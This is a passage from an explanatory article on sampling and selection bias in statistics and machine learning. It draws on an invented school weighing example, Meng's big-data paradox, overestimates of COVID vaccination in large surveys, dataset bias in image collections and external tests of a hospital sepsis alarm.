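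A hospital dataset from Caracas, which Boeken and colleagues discuss, shows why it can be hard to tell which of these rows applies. It contains the medical records of women tested for cervical cancer. Somebody might use it to build a screening tool for all women, with age and medical history as inputs. But the women may have come to the hospital because they had symptoms, and symptoms are related to cancer even among women of the same age and history. If so, this case is like the sports club, and the tool would probably overestimate the risk for women who never thought of seeing a doctor. The records of age, history and diagnosis aren't enough to determine why the women came.

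### Why more volunteers do not help

Repeating the invitation in a hundred schools would not correct the line. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that shows why. For any sample, however it came about,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample, coded as 1 for people who are in it and 0 for those who aren't. The formula holds no matter how people came to be in the sample, because it only rearranges the definitions of an average and a correlation. It is exact whenever the recorded values are correct.

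For the invented school, the quantity to average is the residual, because a wrong average residual is what puts the line too low. With f = 0.368, σ = 7 kg and ρ = −0.16, the formula gives

−0.16 × 1.31 × 7 kg ≈ −1.47 kg,

which is the shift found earlier. The number of children in the sample does not appear in the formula, only their share of the population. A hundred schools with the same selection rule have the same f, ρ and σ, so the line is still 1.47 kg too low.

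For comparison, the average of n children drawn at random from the school is typically off by about 7/√n kg. That equals 1.47 kg when

n = (7/1.47)² ≈ 23.

So any number of volunteers, even a million, determines the average weight for a height no better than about 23 randomly chosen children would. (The 23 need not all be the same height, provided the slope of the line is known.)

Extra volunteers make the teacher more confident. When 368 children volunteer from one school of 1,000, the usual 95% margin of error for the average residual is about 0.7 kg either way, which is half the actual error. With a hundred such schools, the margin shrinks to about 0.07 kg, a twentieth of the actual error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

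Persuading a larger share of the same children to come is more useful. If 80% came and the correlation stayed at −0.16, the line would be only about 0.56 kg too low, about as accurate as one fitted to a random sample of 156 children. But the correlation might not stay the same, as the regional boys in Victoria showed.

Meng developed the formula for population averages, with election polls as the main example. In a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to the pollsters was about −0.005, which most researchers would treat as zero. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, estimate Trump's share of the vote about as well as a random sample of 400. Such a small correlation matters this much because the survey leaves out 99% of the electorate. With f = 0.01,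 the middle term of the formula is about 10, compared with 1.31 for the school.

Meng leaves the harder problem of predictions for individuals to a later paper. In the school example, the formula covers how high the line sits overall, but not its slope or shape. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper about data collected passively from complex social systems, reaches a similar conclusion for machine learning and cites as a parallel Meng's result that more data is a very inefficient remedy for faults in sampling.

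### The vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely check a large voluntary survey against the truth. They could during the COVID-19 pandemic, because governments counted vaccine doses while several surveys were asking people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three American surveys from early 2021 with the federal count kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

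| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 percentage points |

The largest survey was the least accurate. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. According to Meng's formula, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering was enough to cause an error this large, because the survey reached only about one American adult in a thousand each week.

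A held-out test would not have detected the error. If the Facebook team had split a week's answers into two random halves, the two halves would have given vaccination rates within about half a percentage point of each other, but both rates would have been far too high.

The three surveys differed mainly in how they found people. The Facebook survey invited active users through their news feeds. The Census Bureau wrote to households for which it had a phone number or email address, about 81% of those on its list. Ipsos recruited a standing panel by post from a list of addresses, and lent tablets to members without internet access. The Facebook sample had far too few people without a college degree, who were also less likely to be vaccinated. The survey's results were not adjusted for education.

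But adjusting for education and race was not enough. The Census Bureau adjusted for both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also adjusted one round of the Axios–Ipsos panel only for age and sex, as a crude version of Facebook's method. The panel's estimate was then 2 points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the difference must therefore have come from who answered, in ways that age and sex don't capture. Bradley and colleagues mention political allegiance and living in the countryside as likely factors, but neither of the large surveys adjusted for them.

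The researchers who ran the Facebook survey disagreed with an earlier version of this analysis. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that the survey did well at its intended goals, that the data defect correlation applies only to estimating a population figure at one moment, and that it doesn't account for measurement error. The last point is fair, because if some people wrongly reported being vaccinated, part of the 17 points has nothing to do with who took part. Bradley and colleagues accept that their calculation doesn't separate these two sources of error.

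The evidence on whether the survey met its goals is mixed. The team meant it mainly for comparisons between places and over time, but its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as the level. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement) but fairly well by May (0.78). The CDC's count is also imperfect. Allowing for a 5% error in it, Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook overestimate at 14 to 20 points. In a blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), they add that the CDC may have counted too many first doses, in which case the surveys were even further off.

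A similar result appeared in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys there with the government's vaccination records for May to September 2021. Both surveys overestimated vaccination, and the one with a typical sample of 25,000 was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

Small surveys are not reliably better, though. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at, two missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them the error was too large to be explained by chance, and 24 of those 29 were too high. The typical error was 9.8 percentage points. But seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 were too low. An analyst who had learned the usual direction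 of the error from those early surveys and corrected the later ones accordingly would have made most of them worse.

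## Can anything in the collected data reveal the bias?

Bradley and colleagues could measure the errors in the vaccination surveys because the government was counting doses separately. A teacher with a spreadsheet of volunteers has no such count. Analysing the spreadsheet more carefully usually can't replace it, because a school where the fitted line is right and a school where it is too low can produce the same spreadsheet.

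### Two schools with the same spreadsheet

In the biased school, the invented one where heavy children are less likely to volunteer, the volunteers' weights scatter around a line 1.47 kg below the true one. An unbiased school could have children who really are 1.47 kg lighter at every height than the biased school's children, and whose weight doesn't affect whether they volunteer.

| | Biased school | Unbiased school |
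|---|---|---|
| True line | 0.7 × height − 63 | 0.7 × height − 64.47 |
| Chance of coming, child 10 kg heavier than expected | 27% | 36.8% |
| Chance of coming, child 10 kg lighter than expected | 49% | 36.8% |
| Share of all children who come | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Line among the volunteers | 0.7 × height − 64.47 | 0.7 × height − 64.47 |
| Scatter among the volunteers | 7 kg | 7 kg |

The volunteers' heights and weights follow the same distribution in both schools. Any calculation on the spreadsheet, from taking an average to training a neural network, therefore gives the same result in both, apart from random sampling differences. More volunteers would only give the teacher a more precise estimate of that shared distribution.

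Hennig (2021) calls two possibilities empirically indistinguishable if no event in the data is more probable under one than under the other (*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*). Suppose the teacher devises a check for bias that flags 5% of the spreadsheets from unbiased schools. It will also flag 5% of those from biased schools, so a flag gives the teacher no evidence of bias.

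Many other schools fit the spreadsheet too. If light children were the ones who tended to decline, the true line could be 0.7 × height − 65.94, and the teacher's line would be too high. Franks, Airoldi and Rubin (2016), in *Non-standard conditionally specified models for non-ignorable missing data*, develop a formula, which they trace to the statistician John Tukey, that produces such cases at will. For children of a given height, it says that

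frequency of a weight among absent children ∝ frequency among volunteers × odds that a child of that weight stays away.

The teacher can use the spreadsheet to estimate how common each weight is among volunteers, but has to assume how the odds of staying away change with weight. If those odds rise by about 5% with each extra kilogram, the absent children's weights follow the same bell curve as the volunteers', shifted up by 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 kg. If the odds don't change with weight, the absent children's weights follow the same curve with no shift. The spreadsheet fits both assumptions equally well.

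The same problem arises with distributions of any shape, not just bell curves. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) start from any model in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. They fit it to the data and separate the result into a part about the recorded values and a part about the missing values given the recorded ones. They then replace the second part with the one that would hold if the values were missing at random. The fit stays exactly the same, because the replaced part describes only values that nobody recorded. But the two models generally predict different missing values.

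Some published tests are meant to detect selection on the outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test assumes a particular family of models, and that the data can confirm only how well that family fits the recorded values. A significant result may mean that selection took place, or that the assumed family is wrong.

### Why the usual checks pass

A residual plot shows each volunteer's residual against height. In the biased school, the points scatter evenly above and below zero at every height, because selection lowered the volunteers' average weight by the same amount at every height and the fitted line dropped with it.

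In cross-validation, the teacher divides the spreadsheet into, say, five parts and repeats the held-out test with each part in turn. This makes the score less dependent on a single split, but all five parts consist of volunteers, and the average RMSE is still about 7 kg.

A model is well calibrated if things it rates as 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. At 140 cm, the teacher's model gives a 5.1% chance of weighing more than 45 kg, and 5.1% of the volunteers of that height do. In the biased school as a whole, the share is 7.7%.

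Selection can affect subgroup scores. In Victoria's opt-in round, the boys' mean z-score was 0.22 higher than the girls', but in the opt-out round it was only 0.04 higher. An analyst with only the opt-in data would have noticed the gap, but would probably have taken it for a real difference between boys and girls. Adding sex to the model would then improve the held-out score and build the bias into the predictions for girls.

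Another approach is to train several models and see where they disagree. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko, 2024) studies classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, when the chance that an example has a label depends on both its inputs and the label. In this setting, a single model's confidence can be badly misleading. They train a group of classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but differ as much as possible on the unlabelled ones, and trust predictions on which the group agrees. At the school, this could flag a height at which hardly any children volunteered. But at 140 cm, where there are plenty of volunteers, every model that fits them well will agree on a weight that is 1.47 kg too low.

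### Traces in the residuals and the heights

Some selection rules leave evidence in the collected data. Suppose every child volunteers except those more than 7 kg heavier than expected for their height, who are about 16% of the school. The fitted line is 2.0 kg too low. No volunteer is more than about 9 kg above it, while about 7% of them are more than 9 kg below it, so the residual plot is clearly lopsided. The scatter also shrinks, which lowers the held-out RMSE to about 5.6 kg and makes the model look better than it would if every child had volunteered.

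However, the teacher can read the lopsided plot as a sign of selection only by assuming that residuals in the whole school are symmetric. Real weights are not symmetric, since the steps on the WHO scale cover more kilograms towards the top. Cutting off the top of such a distribution could make it look more symmetric, so a symmetric residual plot doesn't rule out selection either.

Heights offer another clue. In the biased school, the chance of coming depends on weight relative to height. Suppose it depends instead on the weight on the scales, falling by the same proportion per kilogram. Tall children weigh more, so they now come less often too. Each extra centimetre adds 0.7 kg on average and lowers the chance of coming by about 0.7 × 3% = 2.1%. If heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the average volunteer is

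0.021 × 49 ≈ 1.03 cm

shorter than the average pupil. The fitted line is still 1.47 kg too low. With 368 volunteers, luck would typically move the average height by less than 0.4 cm, so a school that knew the average height of all its pupils would probably notice the gap. National tables are a poorer standard, since one school's children can easily be a centimetre shorter than the national average for other reasons.

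| Who tends to stay away | Average height of the volunteers | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Same as the school's | Right |
| Tall children, whatever their weight | Lower | Right if the true relation is straight |
| Children who weigh a lot | About 1 cm lower | 1.47 kg too low |
| Children who are heavy for their height | Same as the school's | 1.47 kg too low |

The simplest test for changed inputs is to compare average heights. More general tests compare the whole distribution of heights, or train a second model to tell volunteers from other pupils by their inputs. If the second model does better than guessing, the inputs differ. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that such detection is possible but difficult in theory, and feasible in practice.

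Even a perfect test of this kind would not reliably show whether the line is right. It would detect that tall children are missing, which does no harm if the relation is straight. But it would miss the bias that arises when the absent children are heavy for their height. Adding inputs to the test helps only if they are related to why children stayed away. For example, a test that included sports club membership would detect that club members were eager to be measured.

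### When the school knows everybody's height

Suppose the school has a list of every pupil's height but not their weight. In machine-learning terms, these heights are unlabelled data from the target population. Garg and colleagues asked whether such data, together with complete knowledge of the labelled source (here the volunteers), are enough to work out a model's accuracy on the target population.

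They proved that, without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary model is identified only if the relation of output to input in the new population is identified. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. The school would therefore need to know how weight is distributed at each height among all its pupils to work out the error of any model that somebody might propose. With that knowledge, it could also fit the right line, so estimating the error is no easier than removing it.

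The proof starts with two different relations that both fit all the school's data, then constructs a model whose error depends on which is true. Garg and colleagues work with classifiers, so an equivalent example is predicting whether a child weighs more than 45 kg. At every height, more children exceed that weight in the biased school than in the unbiased one, so the constructed model answers "no" for every child. At 140 cm, it is wrong about 7.7% of the children in the biased school and 5.1% in the unbiased one. The two schools can have identical lists of heights and identical spreadsheets, so no method can give the right error rate for both. The same is true of the teacher's line, whose RMSE is 7.15 kg in one school and 7.00 kg in the other.

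An assumption about how the populations differ can remove the ambiguity, but different assumptions give different answers. Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. With made-up numbers for the school, suppose there are 100 volunteers:

- 20 are heavy, and 16 of those are tall;
- 80 are of ordinary weight, and 32 of those are tall.

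According to the school's list, 52% of all pupils are tall, compared with 48% of the volunteers. If tall children stayed away because of their height, the share of heavy children at each height is the same in the whole school as among the volunteers, and about 21% of pupils are heavy. If heavy children stayed away because of their weight, 80% of heavy children and 40% of the others are tall throughout the school, as among the volunteers, which gives 52% tall pupils only if 30% of pupils are heavy. A model that predicts "ordinary" for everyone misclassifies 20% of the volunteers, but either about 21% or 30% of the school, depending on why children stayed away.

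*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Its method does not assume a type of shift, but it needs two batches of unlabelled examples from the new population with different proportions of positive cases, so a single list of heights would not be enough.

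Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method, though their own result shows that it must fail for some kinds of shift. If a classifier gets 10% of the held-out examples wrong, they find the confidence level below which 10% of the held-out examples fall. The share of new examples below that level is the estimated error rate. On several natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the better version of the method estimated accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average. It did much worse when the new photographs showed unfamiliar subtypes of the familiar categories, where its estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets, though rival methods did worse still. The school has this harder problem if a type of child is largely missing from the spreadsheet.

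Han, Qu and colleagues (July 2026) study models that give a set of possible answers instead of one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, they construct two target populations that have the same labelled source and the same inputs but need different sets. Without labels from the target, any method that is safe for both populations must give needlessly large sets for one of them. At the school, the equivalent might be a weight that only 5% of children 140 cm tall exceed. That weight is 46.5 kg in the biased school and 45.0 kg in the unbiased one, so a cautious nurse has to use 46.5 kg in both. Weighing some children from the whole target population would help, but collecting more heights would not.

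### What extra assumptions can do

Han and colleagues' result does not apply when an assumption ties the new population closely enough to the old one. Several recent papers explore such assumptions. *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) deals with yes-or-no outcomes when the inputs are known for everyone. It assumes that the people with missing outcomes differ from the others according to a formula of a particular shape, and adds a restriction that leaves only one solution. A school that accepted these assumptions could estimate how selection depends on being heavy, but the estimate would not show whether the formula has the right shape.

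Data can sometimes refute a particular account of why values are missing. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives an example. Suppose a survey has two yes-or-no questions and people may leave either blank. There are nine possible responses, so it takes eight free numbers to describe how common each one is. The paper's models have only seven parameters here, so they cannot fit every pattern, and a bad enough fit is evidence against them. This doesn't contradict Molenberghs and colleagues, because rejecting one model leaves many others that fit. The test also needs people who answered only one of the questions, and the school has no partial records of the children who declined.

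A teacher who instead tries several correction methods cannot take their agreement as evidence that the bias is gone, because they may all share the same false assumption. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that, with enough data, all methods that assume values are missing at random converge to the same answer whether or not the assumption is true, provided they impose nothing that conflicts with that answer.

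Mathur and colleagues want researchers to justify the assumption by what they know about why values go missing. They restate it as a condition on what causes what, which also shows that using an extra variable can add bias. Suppose a family's diet affects both a child's weight and whether the child takes school dinners. Parents who are good with paperwork are more likely to sign up for dinners and to return the nurse's form. If diet and paperwork are unrelated, and the dinners themselves don't affect weight, the volunteers are typical. But among children who take school dinners, diet and paperwork become related, just as tumour size and dose did among patients with similar images. A teacher who used school dinners to fill in the missing weights would therefore introduce a bias. In data on changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, Mathur and colleagues concluded that income was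 a variable of this kind, and that including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

### Early and late, high and low participation

Besides the heights and weights, the nurse may know which children came after the first letter and which came only after a reminder. If so, the teacher can compare the two groups at the same height. If the late group is 1 kg heavier, the children who never came may be heavier still, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

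The inference assumes that the families who never came were reluctant in the same way as the late ones, only more so. That is plausible if families are hesitant about having their children weighed, but less so if the late families had merely lost the letter while those who stayed away had decided against it at once. Finding no difference between early and late children doesn't rule out bias either, since the parents of heavy children may refuse outright and never appear in the late group.

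Comparing schools or districts with high and low participation requires a different assumption, that the places would have similar children if everyone took part. Ridler, Townsend and colleagues (2009) made this comparison for England's National Obesity Observatory in *Detailed Analysis of the 2007/08 National Dataset*, using results from the national weighing programme. Among 10- and 11-year-olds in 101 local health areas, the measured obesity rate was 0.17 percentage points lower for each extra percentage point of children who missed the weighing. Those who missed it included children who were absent that day as well as those who refused. Chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 2% of the time. Among 4- and 5-year-olds in 91 areas, there was no clear relation.

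If the areas differed in nothing else, the slope would imply that about 37% of the unmeasured older children were obese, compared with about 21% of all children that age. But the same analysis found higher participation in more deprived areas, where obesity is more common. Deprived areas would therefore tend to have both high participation and high obesity even if weight did not affect who was measured. The relation was also weak, with differences in missed weighings accounting for only about 5% of the variation in obesity between areas.

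Following the same areas over time avoids some of this difficulty, though obesity may also change as participation rises. The official report *NCMP trends in children's BMI* leaves 2006/07 to 2008/09 out of the older children's obesity trend because of the underestimates in the programme's early years.

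## How much do scores fall when models are tested on new data?

Since the collected data rarely reveal the bias, the obvious next step is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data that somebody collected separately from its training data. Researchers have often done this, and scores usually fall, sometimes by half. But it is hard to tell from the size of a fall how skewed the original sample was. In the invented biased school, weighing every child would raise the RMSE of the teacher's line by only 0.15 kg, although the line is 1.47 kg too low. A much larger rise could have nothing to do with who volunteered. There are at least four possible causes:

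- **A selected sample.** The new data include the sort of children who stayed away.
- **Changed conditions.** The nurse weighs the new children in their winter coats.
- **Different labelling.** The new weights are parents' estimates, not readings from the scales.
- **Harder cases.** The new children are teenagers, whose weights vary more at any given height, so every model makes larger errors.

Most published comparisons mix several of these.

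### Training on one collection, testing on another

In 2011, object-recognition researchers usually trained and tested a model on the same collection of photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier on each of six popular collections to find photographs containing a car, then tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is 100 if every photograph with a car ranks above every photograph without one.

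| Training collection | Score on its own test photographs | Average score on the other five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The classifier trained on Caltech-101 had by far the best score on test data from its own dataset, about three times the PASCAL classifier's score on PASCAL data, but it did worse than the PASCAL classifier on other datasets.

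Harder photographs can't explain the fall in the overall average, because each collection's test photographs count equally towards 53.4 and 27.5. They can explain much of the fall for a particular pair. The ImageNet classifier scored 57.4 on ImageNet's own test photographs but 11.4 on SUN09, a collection of whole scenes. SUN09's own classifier scored only 28.2 on SUN09. So about 29 of the 46 points would be lost even with a classifier trained on SUN09, and about 17 come from training on ImageNet instead.

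Scores did not always fall. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test images and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, mainly because two of those datasets were very easy.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes: collectors had looked for different kinds of picture, photographers tend to frame an object in similar ways, labellers use words differently, and the collections contained different examples of "not a car". They tested the last cause separately by keeping each collection's own cars in the test but replacing the other pictures with a mixture from all six collections. For three of the collections, performance in locating objects fell by about 20%, so a classifier can score well partly because the collection it was trained on contains few other things that resemble a car.

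They also trained a classifier to name the collection a photograph came from. With twelve collections, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Each collection had recognisable features, even though most of the makers had tried to sample the visual world as broadly as possible.

These signatures persist in much larger collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three collections of between 12 million and a billion images from the internet. A neural network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% by guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. The network still reached 68.4% when Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, so it wasn't relying only on fine traces of how the files had been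 compressed.

Liu and He then divided a single collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. On new images, it did no better than guessing. A network would also be unable to tell a random held-out fifth of a collection from the rest, because both have the features that distinguish that collection from others.

A model trained on a collection with a recognisable signature may still work well on other data, just as a shortage of tall volunteers does no harm if weight rises with height in a straight line. So Liu and He also trained general-purpose image models on each of six collections and tested each model on the other collections as well as its own. On every collection, the model trained on that collection did best. The gap was tiny between DataComp and LAION, which come from the same crawl of the web, and large between DataComp and YFCC, which comes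 from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A model trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the best average score.

### The same recipe, but harder photographs

The makers of those collections had different aims, so different results aren't surprising. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such differences by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar upload period, and gave paid online workers much the same instructions for checking the labels.

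Every model tested did worse on the new data. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72% correct, and the others fell by similar amounts. On CIFAR-10, scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

Chance could account for about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues think a difference between the old and new photographs is a more likely cause than overfitting to the old test sets. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same images for almost ten years, which is the mistake Seldin warns against. If that had caused the drop, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers all models' scores by the same amount.

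The researchers showed how much the choice of photographs matters. Several workers had looked at each candidate photograph and said whether it showed, for example, a throne. The share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers made three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool, and the sets differed only in how the researchers used selection frequency to choose the photographs.

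| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any photograph with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The photographs with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail in the last step of data collection therefore changed the scores by 14 points. The harder images may be harder only for the models. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the difficult new images as on the old ones.

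The first row of the table is still puzzling, because the new photographs had the same selection frequency as the originals and should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Each frequency came from only about ten workers, so it was noisy. If eight out of ten workers approved a photograph, 80% of people might approve it, or it might be a doubtful photograph that happened to get generous workers. The fresh pool from Flickr contained many doubtful photographs, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. Eight approvals were therefore more likely to be luck for a new photograph than for an old one. This is the same regression towards the average that Galton found in the children of tall parents.

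Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph from both sets to 40 workers. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new ones were harder. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. About 70% of the fall in accuracy therefore came from the way the new test set was put together.

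ImageNet's makers kept only photographs that a convincing majority of workers recognised. The original test set is therefore also a selected sample, chosen to be easy, and the old score should not be taken as the right one. Someone who photographs things around the house with a phone will take many pictures that would have failed that check. This user meets harder cases than the test set contains because the selection left them out.

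### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Medical models give clearer examples of the other causes. The best-known is an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to a large share of American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. It used a large sample of 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

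Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it went off for 18% of all patients.

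The researchers mostly blamed Epic's labels, not its choice of hospitals, for the difference in performance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. With those labels, an alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can improve the model's measured performance without helping the patient. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

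Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) later isolated the effect of labelling in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The model had been trained on the definition that gave 0.89, so changing the labels can raise a score as well as lower it. The spread of 0.09 is a large fraction of the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

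Dutta and colleagues also tested one model, with one definition of sepsis, on harder cases. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Very ill patients often look as if they might have sepsis whether they do or not. This could also explain differences between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which Epic's model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A model could score poorly at such a hospital even if it had been fitted to a perfectly representative sample of the country's patients.

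*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the sepsis model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. This range is too wide for any single figure to represent the model's accuracy.

The second version has done better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so scores did not generally fall. But each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, and the researchers say they can't tell how well it would have done without this adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold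 at 14 and another at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

The new data also leave out some patients. In a patient's first hour, the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. The definition of sepsis also requires that doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. If the model tends to miss the same patients as the doctors, the measured accuracy is too high. New data can omit the same kinds of patients as the original data.

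### Children missing from medical images

In the case closest to the school's, the missing group is children. Lu, Hua and Erdman, in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 181 public collections of medical images and found that less than 1% of the data came from children, who are about a quarter of the world's population. Of almost 19,000 magnetic resonance images suitable for training models to diagnose diseases such as cancer, five were of children.

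Researchers trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, then tested them on healthy patients of different ages. False alarms were more common in younger patients, and the rate reached 50% in the youngest group, who were under about two years old. This is probably because a baby's heart normally takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a model that has learned what is normal from adults will find many healthy babies abnormal.

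This would hardly show up in an ordinary held-out test. If a group makes up 1% of the test images and the model misclassifies half of them, those errors add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

Unlike the school, a developer of medical models could find the gap by counting patients in each age group. But 65 of the 181 collections don't report age. Developers of large general-purpose models often make this problem worse by combining existing collections. Lu and colleagues found eight combined collections whose sources had given patients' ages. The compilers had dropped the ages from all eight, so later users can't see which age groups are missing.

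Even here, selection is not fully isolated, because X-rays of babies and adults can differ in how staff take them as well as in anatomy. Most studies that do isolate selection create it deliberately by choosing a subset of complete records, as Dockès and colleagues did with UK Biobank.

### What is a held-out score worth?

Because the falls are so large and varied, some researchers doubt that held-out scores mean much. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that testing image models on withheld images has little statistical foundation. A developer wants to know a model's accuracy over every image it might be given, but tests it on images that were convenient to collect. By Meng's formula, the error in the measured accuracy depends on the correlation between whether an image is in the collection and whether the model gets it right. Nobody can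 estimate this correlation from the collection alone, and without an assumption about it, the formula puts no useful limit on the error.

Their main concern is safety. They cite a target for road vehicles of no more than one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Even a small unknown bias in the test images makes it impossible to show that a model meets a target like that.

One of their calculations goes too far. They suppose a correlation of 0.1, work out that a developer would have to collect half of all possible images to get within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy, and conclude that no dataset will ever be large enough. But when a collection contains only a tiny share of all images, the correlation can't be anywhere near 0.1, as a limit they give themselves implies. It is more informative to ask how much likelier easy images are to get in. Suppose a model is right about 90%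 of all images, and the images it gets right are twice as likely to enter the test set as those it gets wrong. The test then gives

(0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 94.7%,

whether the world contains a million images or 10²⁰. This is misleading, since the true error rate is nearly double the measured one, but it isn't worthless. Their central point survives, because the developer can't find the factor of two anywhere in the test set.

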